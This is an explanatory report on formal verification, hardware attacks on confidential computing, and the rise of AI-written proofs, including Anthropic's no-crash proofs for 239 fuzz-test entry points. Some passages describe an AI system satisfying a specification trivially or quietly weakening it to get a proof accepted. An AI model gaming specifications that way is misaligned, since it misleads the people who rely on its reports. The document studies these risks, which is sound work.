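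A proof that runs from a specification to Verilog would not detect the change, because the Verilog describes the circuit the designer sent to the factory. A signing device altered this way could have a sound end-to-end proof and still use keys that an attacker can guess. *Provably safe systems* cites another attack, in which a hidden capacitor gains charge whenever the chip runs a rare instruction and eventually opens a backdoor. A digital model could not represent this even if someone added the capacitor to it, because its signals can only be 0 or 1, not a partial charge.

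### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let customers use a rented computer without trusting its owner. The processor encrypts the customer's memory and produces an attestation, a signed report of which software is running under protection. The main server versions are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Georgia Tech's page on *TEE.fail* describes the aim as hardware-backed integrity and confidentiality for entire virtual machines or GPUs.

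In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on these products: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to insert a device called an interposer between the computer's memory modules and their slots. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4 memory and TEE.fail on the newer DDR5. The TEE.fail team noted that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

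*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way the processors encrypt memory. In simplified form, the stored value is:

c = Encrypt(K, address, data)

Writing the same data to the same address again produces the same c. Someone watching the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats, without knowing the key K, and can sometimes work out secrets from the repetitions. Making the encryption also depend on a number that changes with every write would prevent this. Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers did so, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. A repair needs new encryption circuits in the processor, and *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for them unrealistic.

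The attacks broke confidentiality, which made the attestation worthless too. The TEE.fail team extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines, including some that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a machine that doesn't protect its data. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs, so an attacker can run AI workloads outside it. This matters for proposals to use chips to check compliance with AI agreements. Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer used formal verification to analyse TDX attestation in 2021, but any proof about signed reports has to assume that the signing key stays secret.

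SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies had already excluded physical attacks of this kind from their threat models, so the attacks did not contradict their formal claims. But customers buy confidential computing because they do not trust the computer's owner, who can open the case. If the threat model excludes physical access, customers must still trust the owner, or at least the guards at the data centre.

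Attackers don't always need physical access to a machine to break something the makers assumed was safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed used to derive the keys for signing attestations.

Some proposals try to establish that attackers have no physical access to the hardware, instead of protecting it against attackers who do. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) seeks assurance about the data centre where a protected virtual machine runs, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines. Both can make physical access less likely, but the customer still has to trust the people who control the building.

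### Contracts for what a processor may leak

One reply to Spectre is to extend the description of the processor with a leakage contract, which states what a program may reveal while it runs. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*. Let C(p, s) be everything the contract allows program p to reveal when it starts in state s, and let H(p, s) be what an attacker observes on the processor, such as the time taken and the addresses left in the cache. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and all states s and s′:

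C(p, s) = C(p, s′) ⟹ H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

Suppose s and s′ differ only in a secret key. A programmer proves that C is the same for both, using only the contract. A hardware designer proves the implication, without knowing which programs people will run. Together, these proofs show that the attacker's observations do not depend on the key.

A simple contract allows the processor to leak which instructions the program executes and which addresses it uses, but nothing about work that the processor later discards. HACL*'s proofs of secret independence fit this contract. A processor vulnerable to Spectre violates it. Designers can instead choose a contract that also allows leaks from work done after a wrong guess. More processors satisfy that contract, but programmers have more to prove.

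Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023) built a tool that proves such contracts from a processor's circuit description, and used it on three open-source RISC-V processors, including Ibex, which Parfait also uses. The proofs cover every program, but all three processors are simple. Outsiders cannot do the same for commercial processors from Intel or AMD, whose circuits are secret, so they have to test them. Oleksenko and colleagues (2022), in *Revizor*, ran random programs on Intel processors with pairs of inputs that should leave identical traces in the cache if the processor obeys the contract, so any difference was a violation. The tool found several known leaks, including forms of Spectre, although it was not programmed to look for them specifically. Finding a violation proves that the processor breaks the contract, but finding none does not rule out violations in programs that were not tested.

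Whoever defines H also decides what the attacker can observe. The proofs about the RISC-V processors measure time in clock cycles. In *Hertzbleed* (2022), Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed that some processors change their clock speed according to how much power they use, which depends on the data being processed. A program that takes the same number of cycles for every key can therefore still take a different amount of time for each. This leak worked over a network, although programmers had assumed that an attacker had to be next to the machine to measure power.

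### Time protection in seL4

seL4's confidentiality theorem leaves out timing, and its developers have worked on a separate remedy. Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches and other internal memories, so one can slow another down in ways that depend on a secret. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, changed seL4 to prevent this. The kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the large shared cache. When it switches between groups, it clears the smaller memories inside the core and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing either.

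They tested this by having one program try to send information to another through timing, and estimating how much arrived. The changes closed many channels, but some remained on commercial processors, which had no instruction for clearing all the relevant memories. Wistoff and colleagues (2021) added such an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor and could no longer measure a channel through the state that the instruction cleared.

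*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), by Buckley, Sison and colleagues, formalises time protection and the hardware it needs in a way that can be combined with seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. The method is to identify the stored information that can affect timing and prove that the kernel separates or clears all of it, which doesn't require predicting how long any instruction takes. The proof therefore depends on a complete list of that information. If a manufacturer leaves a prediction table out of the manual, the kernel won't clear it and the theorem won't cover the resulting leak. Time protection also doesn't stop programs on different cores from affecting each other by competing for the connection to memory.

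### What the CHERI proofs cover

Programs normally refer to memory through pointers, which are just numbers. CHERI adds bounds and permissions to each pointer, along with a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. Instructions can narrow a pointer's bounds but never widen them, and if a program tampers with the pointer's bits, the processor removes the tag. Let Reach(s) be all the access rights that a program can obtain from the pointers available to it in state s. The central theorem states that, until the program hands control to another part of the system, every later state s′ satisfies:

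Reach(s′) ⊆ Reach(s)

Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues (2020) proved this in Isabelle for a CHERI version of the MIPS instruction set, and Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2022) did so for Morello, a prototype that Arm built. Both proofs are about the definition of the instruction set, so a mistake in a chip's circuit could still break the property. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) closed this gap for one small processor, CHERIoT-Ibex, by proving that its circuit exchanges the same data with memory as the instruction set's definition requires.

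The theorem holds for faulty and hostile programs too, so nobody has to verify the program first. It limits the damage a program can do but does not make the program correct. In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020), Microsoft's security researchers reviewed the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019 and estimated that CHERI, combined with other measures, would have stopped at least two thirds of them.

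Reach describes only registers and memory, so the theorem does not cover a Spectre-like leak through the cache. The theorem also assumes that only instructions change memory. If an electrical disturbance widened a pointer's stored bounds without changing its tag, the processor would accept the new bounds as genuine.

### Inspecting chips and sealing boxes

To find out whether a factory altered a chip, inspectors can remove its layers one at a time, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One group made 40 small changes to the design files, and the other found 37 of them by comparing the files with pictures of the chips. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and the most advanced processors have much smaller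 ones. Dopant changes are harder to see, but Sugawara and colleagues (2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal them too.

This inspection destroys the chip, so it can only cover a sample. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random from a large batch, would recognise any alteration and find none, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the batch is altered, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Sampling is therefore useful against a manufacturer who alters many chips, but does little against one who alters a single chip and makes sure that it reaches the waterworks. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, has proposed photographing finished chips with infrared light through the back of the silicon. This leaves the chips usable, so owners could inspect the ones they rely on, but the pictures are too coarse to show single transistors.

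Tamper-evident enclosures address attackers who open the device later. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) made a cover with a fine mesh of electrodes. The device derives its secret key from the mesh's measured electrical properties, so damaging the cover destroys the key. They measured 115 covers and tested the design under physical attacks and environmental changes. The cryptographic steps could be formally proved, but the claim that nobody can get through the mesh without changing the measurements rests on those trials.

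*Provably safe systems*, by Tegmark and Omohundro, asks for more than this. It calls for "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack", using sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure, acceleration and electric and magnetic fields, and a formal rule for when the device should erase its keys. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the erasure to put the device out of service. An enclosure also protects only against physical attacks. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted keys from an IBM 4758, a security module whose hardware had the highest American certification for physical security, by sending commands that the module's software accepted.

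### Can a proof extend to a physical object?

Omohundro considers such problems a reason to extend formal models to physics. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* he argued that mechanical, electrical and chemical engineers already work with fairly formal rules, which someone could state precisely and connect to fundamental physics. A proof would only have to give a range for an object's behaviour, not predict it exactly. For example, if a beam's strength certainly lies between a and b, and the load never exceeds L, then L < a is enough to show that the beam holds.

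Omohundro himself raised the main difficulty, which is that an opponent who interferes with the manufacture of steel can make a beam weaker than the engineer's model assumes. He proposes modeling the weak points of each assumption at a deeper level of physics. For Rowhammer, he suggested modeling the memory chip's materials and electromagnetic fields. One could then derive every dangerous pattern of use and translate software so that it provably avoids them. For the most secure infrastructure, he wants proofs that hold against any attacker who obeys the laws of physics.

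According to *Provably safe systems*, any physical system can be approximated by a computation, so the mathematical task is to bound the error of that approximation and work out what the error allows the system to do. Such bounds would be valuable because a model of memory that included the time a row stays open might have predicted RowPress before anyone observed it.

But the laws of physics do not determine what a particular object is made of. Becker and colleagues' altered chip obeys the same laws as the genuine one and differs only in where a few impurities are. A proof about a particular chip would need to include its composition, which has to come from inspection. Omohundro's proposals include trustworthy records of how each part was made and handled. A proof that used these records would then assume that the people and machines keeping them are reliable.

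Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. If a proof depends on a model of the world, he argues, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because someone now has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time listing possible attacks directly. His example is the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should demand a proof that their product is safe for humans, which he thinks would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. His objection is strong against proofs about living organisms but weaker against a proof about a few metal parts, because engineers know the relevant physics well.

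*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written by a supporter of formal verification, takes a position between the two. It accepts that a proof does not rule out side channels or differences between the specification and the world, so it treats proofs as one layer of defence among several. According to the post, Omohundro would rather close the gap between specification and world than fully accept this approach.

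### The wager on an unpickable lock

The eighth project in *Provably Safe AI* is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In ordinary locks the parts that sense the key's shape also check whether it is correct, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro suggested separating the two, so that nothing a person can reach from outside reveals anything about the correct key. Suppose K is the shape of the correct key, t is something else that a person inserts, and Feel(t, K) is everything the person can then sense. For any two shapes K and K′ that differ from t, the lock should satisfy:

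Feel(t, K) = Feel(t, K′)

This is the same kind of comparison as for the device that checks a PIN. In a circuit model the two sides can be exactly equal, but metal parts have play and friction, so a designer could at best prove that the difference stays below some limit. A person with a more sensitive instrument might still detect it.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that it would fail. Goldhaber accepted. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 and Goldhaber $1,000, on these terms:

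- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof does not show that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the lock passes that stage, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. A successful attempt means that Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- If it remains unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody seriously tries to pick one, each gives half his stake to a charity they agree on.

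Goldhaber questioned the requirement for three copies, since even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that an attempt to pick a single lock could damage it and leave the result unclear, and Goldhaber agreed. The design must also allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand.

Other participants asked what would count as picking. One mentioned a key-shaped electronic tool with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. The specification also has to state whether trying many keys counts as picking, since someone who tried a new key every ten seconds would get through 1,000 in less than three hours. One commenter thought that writing such a definition was a large part of the work of the proof, and suggested that an arbiter judge whether the chosen definition was adequate.

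By mid-April 2025 Goldhaber had lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the bet to below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital work to start in the previous six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed things up. At these stakes he breaks even with a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of winning, so by his own estimate the bet had become roughly even or worse for him.

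In early October 2026 the bet is still open, with less than three months until the first deadline, and nobody has presented a qualifying lock in the published discussion. If the deadline passes without one, Hatfield-Dodds will win, but that would be evidence about effort and priorities more than about what is possible. Goldhaber has also objected to calling guaranteed safe AI vaporware, pointing out that several of its researchers planned to do conceptual work first and wait for AI to make proofs easier.

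### What measurement can bound

Measurement works best for disturbances that nobody controls. Engineers can measure how often cosmic rays change bits in memory, add error correction, and calculate the chance of an uncorrectable error within ten years. They can make similar estimates for wear and ordinary manufacturing defects. Measurement can also bound the effects of conditions an attacker influences, as long as the device keeps those conditions within limits. If a chip shuts down whenever its supply voltage leaves a certain range, engineers can test it throughout that range, though they rely on the sensor and on the shutdown being fast enough.

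Measurement cannot show that anyone has identified every relevant quantity. Designers who counted row activations had no reason to limit how long a row stayed open. Similarly, programmers counted clock cycles without considering that the clock might change speed. An inventive attacker looks for such omissions. The cost of an attack is also a poor long-term limit on who can carry it out, since the price of monitoring a server's memory fell from an estimated $170,000 to less than $1,000. Finding no tampering in a random sample of chips gives little assurance that nobody has deliberately altered a particular chip.

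These limits affect the two proposed demonstrators differently. The owners of a waterworks can put a verified gate in a locked room, restrict who enters and replace the gate if its seal is broken. A signing camera has to protect its key from its owner, who can take the camera apart in private.

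## The cost of proofs and the effect of AI-written ones

Verified systems are rare mainly because proofs take so much skilled labour. AI systems now write some of these proofs, and supporters of the demonstrators expect them to make the work much cheaper. seL4's developers published the effort behind each part of the system, which clearly shows how much labour such proofs used to take.

### What the seL4 proof cost

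The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered 7,500 of them, all but the start-up code, and was 200,000 lines of Isabelle long. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of C covered.

Klein breaks down the labour. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools, libraries and methods that later projects could reuse, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself. Assuming 1,700 working hours in a year, the labour per line of C was:

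writing the code: 2.2 × 1,700 / 8,700 ≈ 0.4 hours

proving it: 11 × 1,700 / 7,500 ≈ 2.5 hours

proving it and building the tools: 20 × 1,700 / 7,500 ≈ 4.5 hours

Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, or about 1.4 hours a line. He compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million without providing a proof that the code is correct.

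The ratio of proof to code varies a lot between projects. The team that verified the SCION router wrote about 3.6 lines of annotation per line of Go, and needed about an hour per line. They used the verifier Gobra, which finds many proof steps automatically, while Isabelle users write most of theirs by hand. The hour per line excludes the work on Gobra and the two to three person-years spent on the protocol models.

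Most of the labour on seL4 went into invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every operation of the kernel. One is that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. Another is that if object x refers to object y, the kernel can find x from y. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first and larger of the proof's two main stages. That stage took 8 person-years.

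Some of this labour replaced testing and repair. Before the second stage started, students had used the kernel and other developers had begun porting it to another processor, and they had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof then exposed another 144. For example, the interrupt controller signals "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but in one place the code checked for zero instead. Simple mistakes like this could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

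### Keeping a proof current

The cost of repairing a proof after a change to the code depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it affects. Klein gives three examples from the development of seL4:

| Change | Size | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new call that combines a short sequence of existing calls | One day to design and build | Less than a person-week |
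| Reply capabilities, single-use permissions to answer a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the existing prototype changed and 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

Verifying reply capabilities took at least three times as much effort per line of code as the original proof. The kernel creates a reply capability whenever a program makes a request and deletes it straight after use. Before they were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. Some of those conditions did not hold for the new code, so the team had to change the invariants and prove the changed ones again for the whole kernel.

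Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so with 150 invariants, a new operation creates up to 150 statements to prove. A new invariant also has to hold for every existing operation. The number of statements therefore grows with the number of operations multiplied by the number of invariants, although tools can prove many of them automatically.

Sometimes a proof stops working even though nobody has touched the code. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes code for moving data between buffers that he had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The code is still correct, but the latest version of the automatic prover searches differently and no longer finds the proof. He estimated that repairing it would take several days, which he did not have, so he gave the task to an AI agent. It helped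 that the old code already contained much of the reasoning. (Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools.)

Repairing proofs may be the safest use of AI in verification. When a team speeds up a function or moves it to another processor, the theorem that people already reviewed can stay the same, and the checker will accept only a proof of that theorem. Cheap repair would also help teams like Google's, which lost seL4's guarantee for KataOS by changing the kernel. A team building a camera could adapt the kernel to its hardware and have an AI repair the proofs. But if the change also alters what the kernel is supposed to do, somebody has to review the new specification.

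### How an AI system writes a proof

Language models often produce arguments that sound right but contain a false step. This is a serious weakness for most uses, but in formal verification the proof checker rejects any such step. The model writes a few lines of proof, the checker returns an error or a list of what remains to be proved, and the model tries again. This loop can run thousands of times without human involvement. It also provides training data, because the checker can grade every attempt.

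AI models have quickly become better at writing proofs. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the verification company Galois reported that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole project. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured a related skill, in which a model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications. Models available in 2025 solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas Lean requires more of the argument to be written out.

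The same paper reports that on an easier task in Dafny, where the model only has to supply the proof for a finished program, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. All these rates are from 2025, so today's models would probably do better. But most of the tasks are small, self-contained programs, and the specification is given. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could find 150 connected invariants for a kernel, and no evidence that it could write the specification.

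An AI-written proof about Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol, reportedly took half a day and less than $500, compared with five months for three specialists. But specialists who verify a protocol spend much of their time working out what to prove, as the modelling of WPA2 showed. If the AI system started from definitions that people had already written, its time and cost figures leave out the work of writing them.

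### 239 entry points in 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, in which its Frontier Red Team and the verification firm Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Nickolai Zeldovich, who also worked on Knox and Parfait, is one of the paper's fifteen authors.

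The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library has one or more fuzz tests, short programs whose entry-point function receives a block of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library, for example as an image to decode.

The study turned each test into a theorem by replacing "the inputs we tried" with "every input". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, which can be written for a compiled program P as:

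for every input x: size(x) < 64 MB ⟹ P, given x, exits normally

"Exits normally" means that the program finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code because it should always be true at that point. A test for a compression library might assert that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. If a test contains such an assertion, the theorem also covers the asserted condition.

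Claude wrote proofs for Rocq, whose kernel checked them against the stated properties. Claude succeeded for 239 entry points.

The properties came from existing tests that people had written for a different purpose, so nobody had to write 239 specifications from scratch. It also meant that Claude did not choose what to prove, which matters because an AI system that writes its own specification can make the task easier by requiring less.

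*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a volume of proof that comes to about 750,000 lines for each entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof of 2009. Trustworthy Systems calculated that the seL4 proof would make a stack of paper half a metre high, so at the same rate Claude's proofs would make one of 450 metres. Their length does not measure their difficulty, because they are about machine code, in which one line of C can become many instructions, and an AI system has little reason to be brief. Nobody will read these proofs, so confidence in them has to come from the checker and from the much shorter statements and models that people can read.

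### The faults that the proofs exposed

When a program has a fault, no proof that it never crashes exists, and the place where the attempt fails often points to the cause. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report based on coverage in Interesting Engineering, mentions hundreds of hidden errors and describes several:

- In a decompression routine, a counter could fall below zero, and the program could then write outside its memory.
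- An image decoder failed only when it received about 64 MB of data and had more than 2 GB of memory.
- A program could read outside its memory after a particular sequence of operations on open files.
- libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error made it possible to get round a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder is the best example of what a proof adds to fuzzing. Fuzzers can test far more small files than large ones in the same time, and even a fuzzer that tried large files would have needed to generate the right 64 MB file to find the bug. A proof covers files of that size as well as smaller ones.

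Claude also repaired faults and then proved the repaired versions correct. Those proofs apply only to the patched code, not to older releases. People need to review the patches, because a patch can satisfy a no-crash theorem by making the library reject every unusual file.

### What the theorems cover

All 239 theorems are about particular binaries compiled for RISC-V. Proving theorems about binaries has the large advantage of taking the compiler out of the trusted computing base. But most phones and servers use Arm or x86 processors, and a theorem about the RISC-V binary does not apply to the same library compiled for x86. This matters in practice for C, because a line with undefined behaviour may be harmless when compiled with one compiler and dangerous when compiled with another.

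The size limit excludes some faults. The binary search error appears only in lists with more than about a billion entries. Even at one byte per entry, such a list takes more than a gigabyte, so a theorem about inputs under 64 MB would still hold for the faulty program.

Each program runs in a single thread, which rules out faults caused by two threads changing the same data. The proofs use a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. If the model gives the wrong result for a call that reads a file, every proof that relies on that call might not apply to real Linux. All 239 proofs share this kind of model, so a careful review of the RISC-V and Linux descriptions would benefit all of them.

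The theorems also cover only the code that the fuzz tests call, so a function that no test reaches can contain any fault. A program that never crashes may still compute the wrong result. For example, a photo library that turned every image into a black rectangle would satisfy a theorem that it always exits normally. seL4's proof of functional correctness is a much stronger result, which is one reason the two projects' costs cannot be compared directly.

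Anthropic says the work took a few weeks. This is calendar time, so comparing it with seL4's 11 person-years would also require knowing the price of the computing and the hours people spent on the models and tools. The figure of 239 is a count of successes, not a success rate. EconoTimes reports that Claude failed to prove some targets, and that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

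Anthropic sells Claude and Theorem sells verification, so both gain from a favourable result. Outsiders can check part of the study without trusting either company. With enough computing power, they can run Rocq on the published proofs, and with enough expertise, they can read the models and other trusted components, which Anthropic has also released. They have no similar way to check how much help Claude needed from the team's experts, or how the team chose its targets. An independent group that tried the same method on libraries of its own choice would provide better evidence about cost.

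### Processors and low-level code

Both proposed demonstrators need proofs that reach the hardware, where there is less AI-written work. In one experiment, an AI agent wrote an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, a program that imitates the processor in software. The agent finished in 30 minutes without human help and produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq, from which a tool generated 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed all 265 tests. But an AI had also written the tests and the formal specifications, so if it misunderstood an instruction, the program, its specification and its test could all contain the same mistake. Tests against a commercial chip, like those the light bulb's developers ran, would be independent evidence.

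A researcher at zkSecurity uses AI agents to write programs directly in RISC-V assembly, with correctness proofs in Lean, which avoids the need for a verified compiler. This used to be impractical for anything but short programs, because people are slow to write assembly and even slower to prove it correct, but agents can do this work at little expense.

These projects are about software that runs on a processor or emulates one. Proving properties of a new chip's circuit, or of a kernel that shares the processor among several programs, is a different and larger task. AI-written proofs about such circuits or kernels would be much stronger evidence for the demonstrators than more proofs about libraries.

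### A correct program that locks everyone out

Suppose a waterworks keeps a list of people who may operate its valves, each with a date on which their access ends. A function has to remove the people whose access has expired. Someone writes this specification for the list it returns:

for every person p in the output: p is in the input, and p's access has not expired

It looks sensible, and it rules out the most obvious danger, that a former employee keeps access. An AI system could satisfy it with one line:

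return an empty list

The proof is trivial, since an empty list contains nobody whose access has expired, and any proof checker will accept it. The next morning nobody can close a valve. The specification needs a second condition:

for every person p in the input: if p's access has not expired, then p is in the output

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, has studied how to find such gaps before anyone writes a proof. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) he proposes testing the specification itself with examples of inputs and outputs. Suppose the input contains Ana, whose access is valid, and Ben, whose access ended last month. The correct output is Ana alone, and a good specification has to accept it. The tester then changes the output into something wrong and checks that the specification rejects it:

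| Output | Should the specification accept it? | First condition alone | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ana, Ben | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Nobody | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The last row shows the gap without any program or proof. An automatic solver can do these checks, so it could run them on every specification an AI system writes.

The method still depends on someone who knows the right answers. Suppose Ana's access ends today. The waterworks has to decide whether she may still close a valve this afternoon, but the specification will permit or forbid it depending on whether its author wrote "before" or "on or before". Lahiri calls the general problem the formalisation of user intent. It is hard because the intent exists only in people's heads, and they often have not decided what they want until someone asks.

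### When AI writes the model and the specification

Having AI systems write the specifications too lowers the cost further, but it also makes the result less valuable unless people check the specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case where such work was still useful. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude describe one of the company's software packages in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, welcome this as a way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't prove the code correct.

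One reason is that the proof was about Claude's description of the code. When a model writes a formal version of a program, it can leave out an error case, and every proof about the formal version will still pass. Researchers asked Claude to describe the version of the Raft protocol in etcd, a widely used database, and got back essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Tolmach and Klaus report that such descriptions from the leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

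Another description, of a system called ZooKeeper, contained a subtler mistake. Servers in ZooKeeper vote for a leader, and the real program keeps only the latest vote from each server. The model's description collected votes in a set and never removed the old ones. If server 1 votes for A and then for B, the real program holds one vote, while the description holds two. We can therefore learn little about elections in the real program from a proof based on this description.

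The study by Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving its theorem directly about the compiled binary, so no AI interpretation came between the program and its proof. *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from Monad blockchain developer Category Labs, supports the same choice. The company found that proofs about a design can miss faults when the program differs from the proved model. For another feature, a proof about the C++ code exposed undefined behaviour that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

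When a formal description is unavoidable, engineers can use a tool that translates the program into one by fixed rules. A fault in such a tool tends to affect every program in the same way, so one repair fixes them all. Engineers can also run the description and the program on many random inputs and compare the results, which would probably have exposed the extra votes.

AI-written specifications also contain hypotheses that nothing can satisfy. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, whose authors gave AI systems deliberately wrong statements to translate into Lean. One was: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One system translated the statement faithfully, except that it made x a whole number:

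for every whole number x: 3^x = 5 ⟹ 3^(x+2) = 51

No whole number x satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. An implication that assumes 3^x = 5 for a whole number x is therefore true whatever it concludes, and Lean accepts a proof of it. The CakeML compiler's theorem also once had assumptions that could never be met. A useful safeguard is to require, with every theorem, one concrete example that meets all its assumptions.

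These errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system in which 89.5% of the Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% matched the original meaning, so about a third of those that compiled were wrong. They also cite a study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs, in which other AI systems acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Adding a second AI judge may help less than expected, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

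### What people still have to do

On seL4, the abstract specification took about four months to write, and the proof took 11 person-years. The proof was about 97% of this work, but AI may not be able to take over all of it, because failed proof attempts also helped people work out what the kernel ought to do. The first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed one below it, and about half of these changes concerned faults in the algorithms or the design. An AI system doing the proof will meet the same failures. It can report them, repair the program or weaken the specification without saying so, and a system rewarded when the checker accepts the proof has an incentive to choose whichever is easiest.

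In the original account of the seL4 proof, Klein accepts a related objection, that a proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification, but argues that a specification is easier to reason about. In comparable notation, seL4's specification is a third as long as its C code, but that still leaves thousands of lines for someone to understand. Parfait's 40-line specification is much easier to review because the device does so little.

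June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, warn that AI-written proofs can create a false sense of security. Before AI, a proof about a large program was also evidence that several experts had thought about the program for years. They would usually have noticed if the theorem was empty or the model left out half of the system. A proof that an AI system produces overnight doesn't provide that evidence, but the program is still called "verified".

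Optimists reply that the alternative, repairing faults as they are found, is worse because AI systems already find and exploit faults faster than people can repair them. Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that if AI can automate the hardest parts of verification, security may no longer depend on repairing the next fault before someone exploits it. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of a start-up that builds such tools, told The New York Times that "it is possible to do something that was not possible before". Metz, who interviewed him, reports that companies building these tools hope to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. Metz adds that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that happens once real people use it.

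The optimists have a strong case for properties that are the same for every program. "Never write outside your own memory" can be specified without consulting the customer, and proving it removes a large class of attacks even if nobody writes down what the program is for. The Anthropic study is evidence that AI can prove such properties for existing software on a scale that was previously out of reach. Andronick and Klein's warning applies mainly to properties that are specific to one system, such as which people may operate the valves. A camera or link needs properties of this kind to be secure as well as free of crashes.

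Reviewing formal statements will take expert time even in projects that use proofs heavily. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team does not promise all three agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check, and the developers built an interactive viewer to make this easier.

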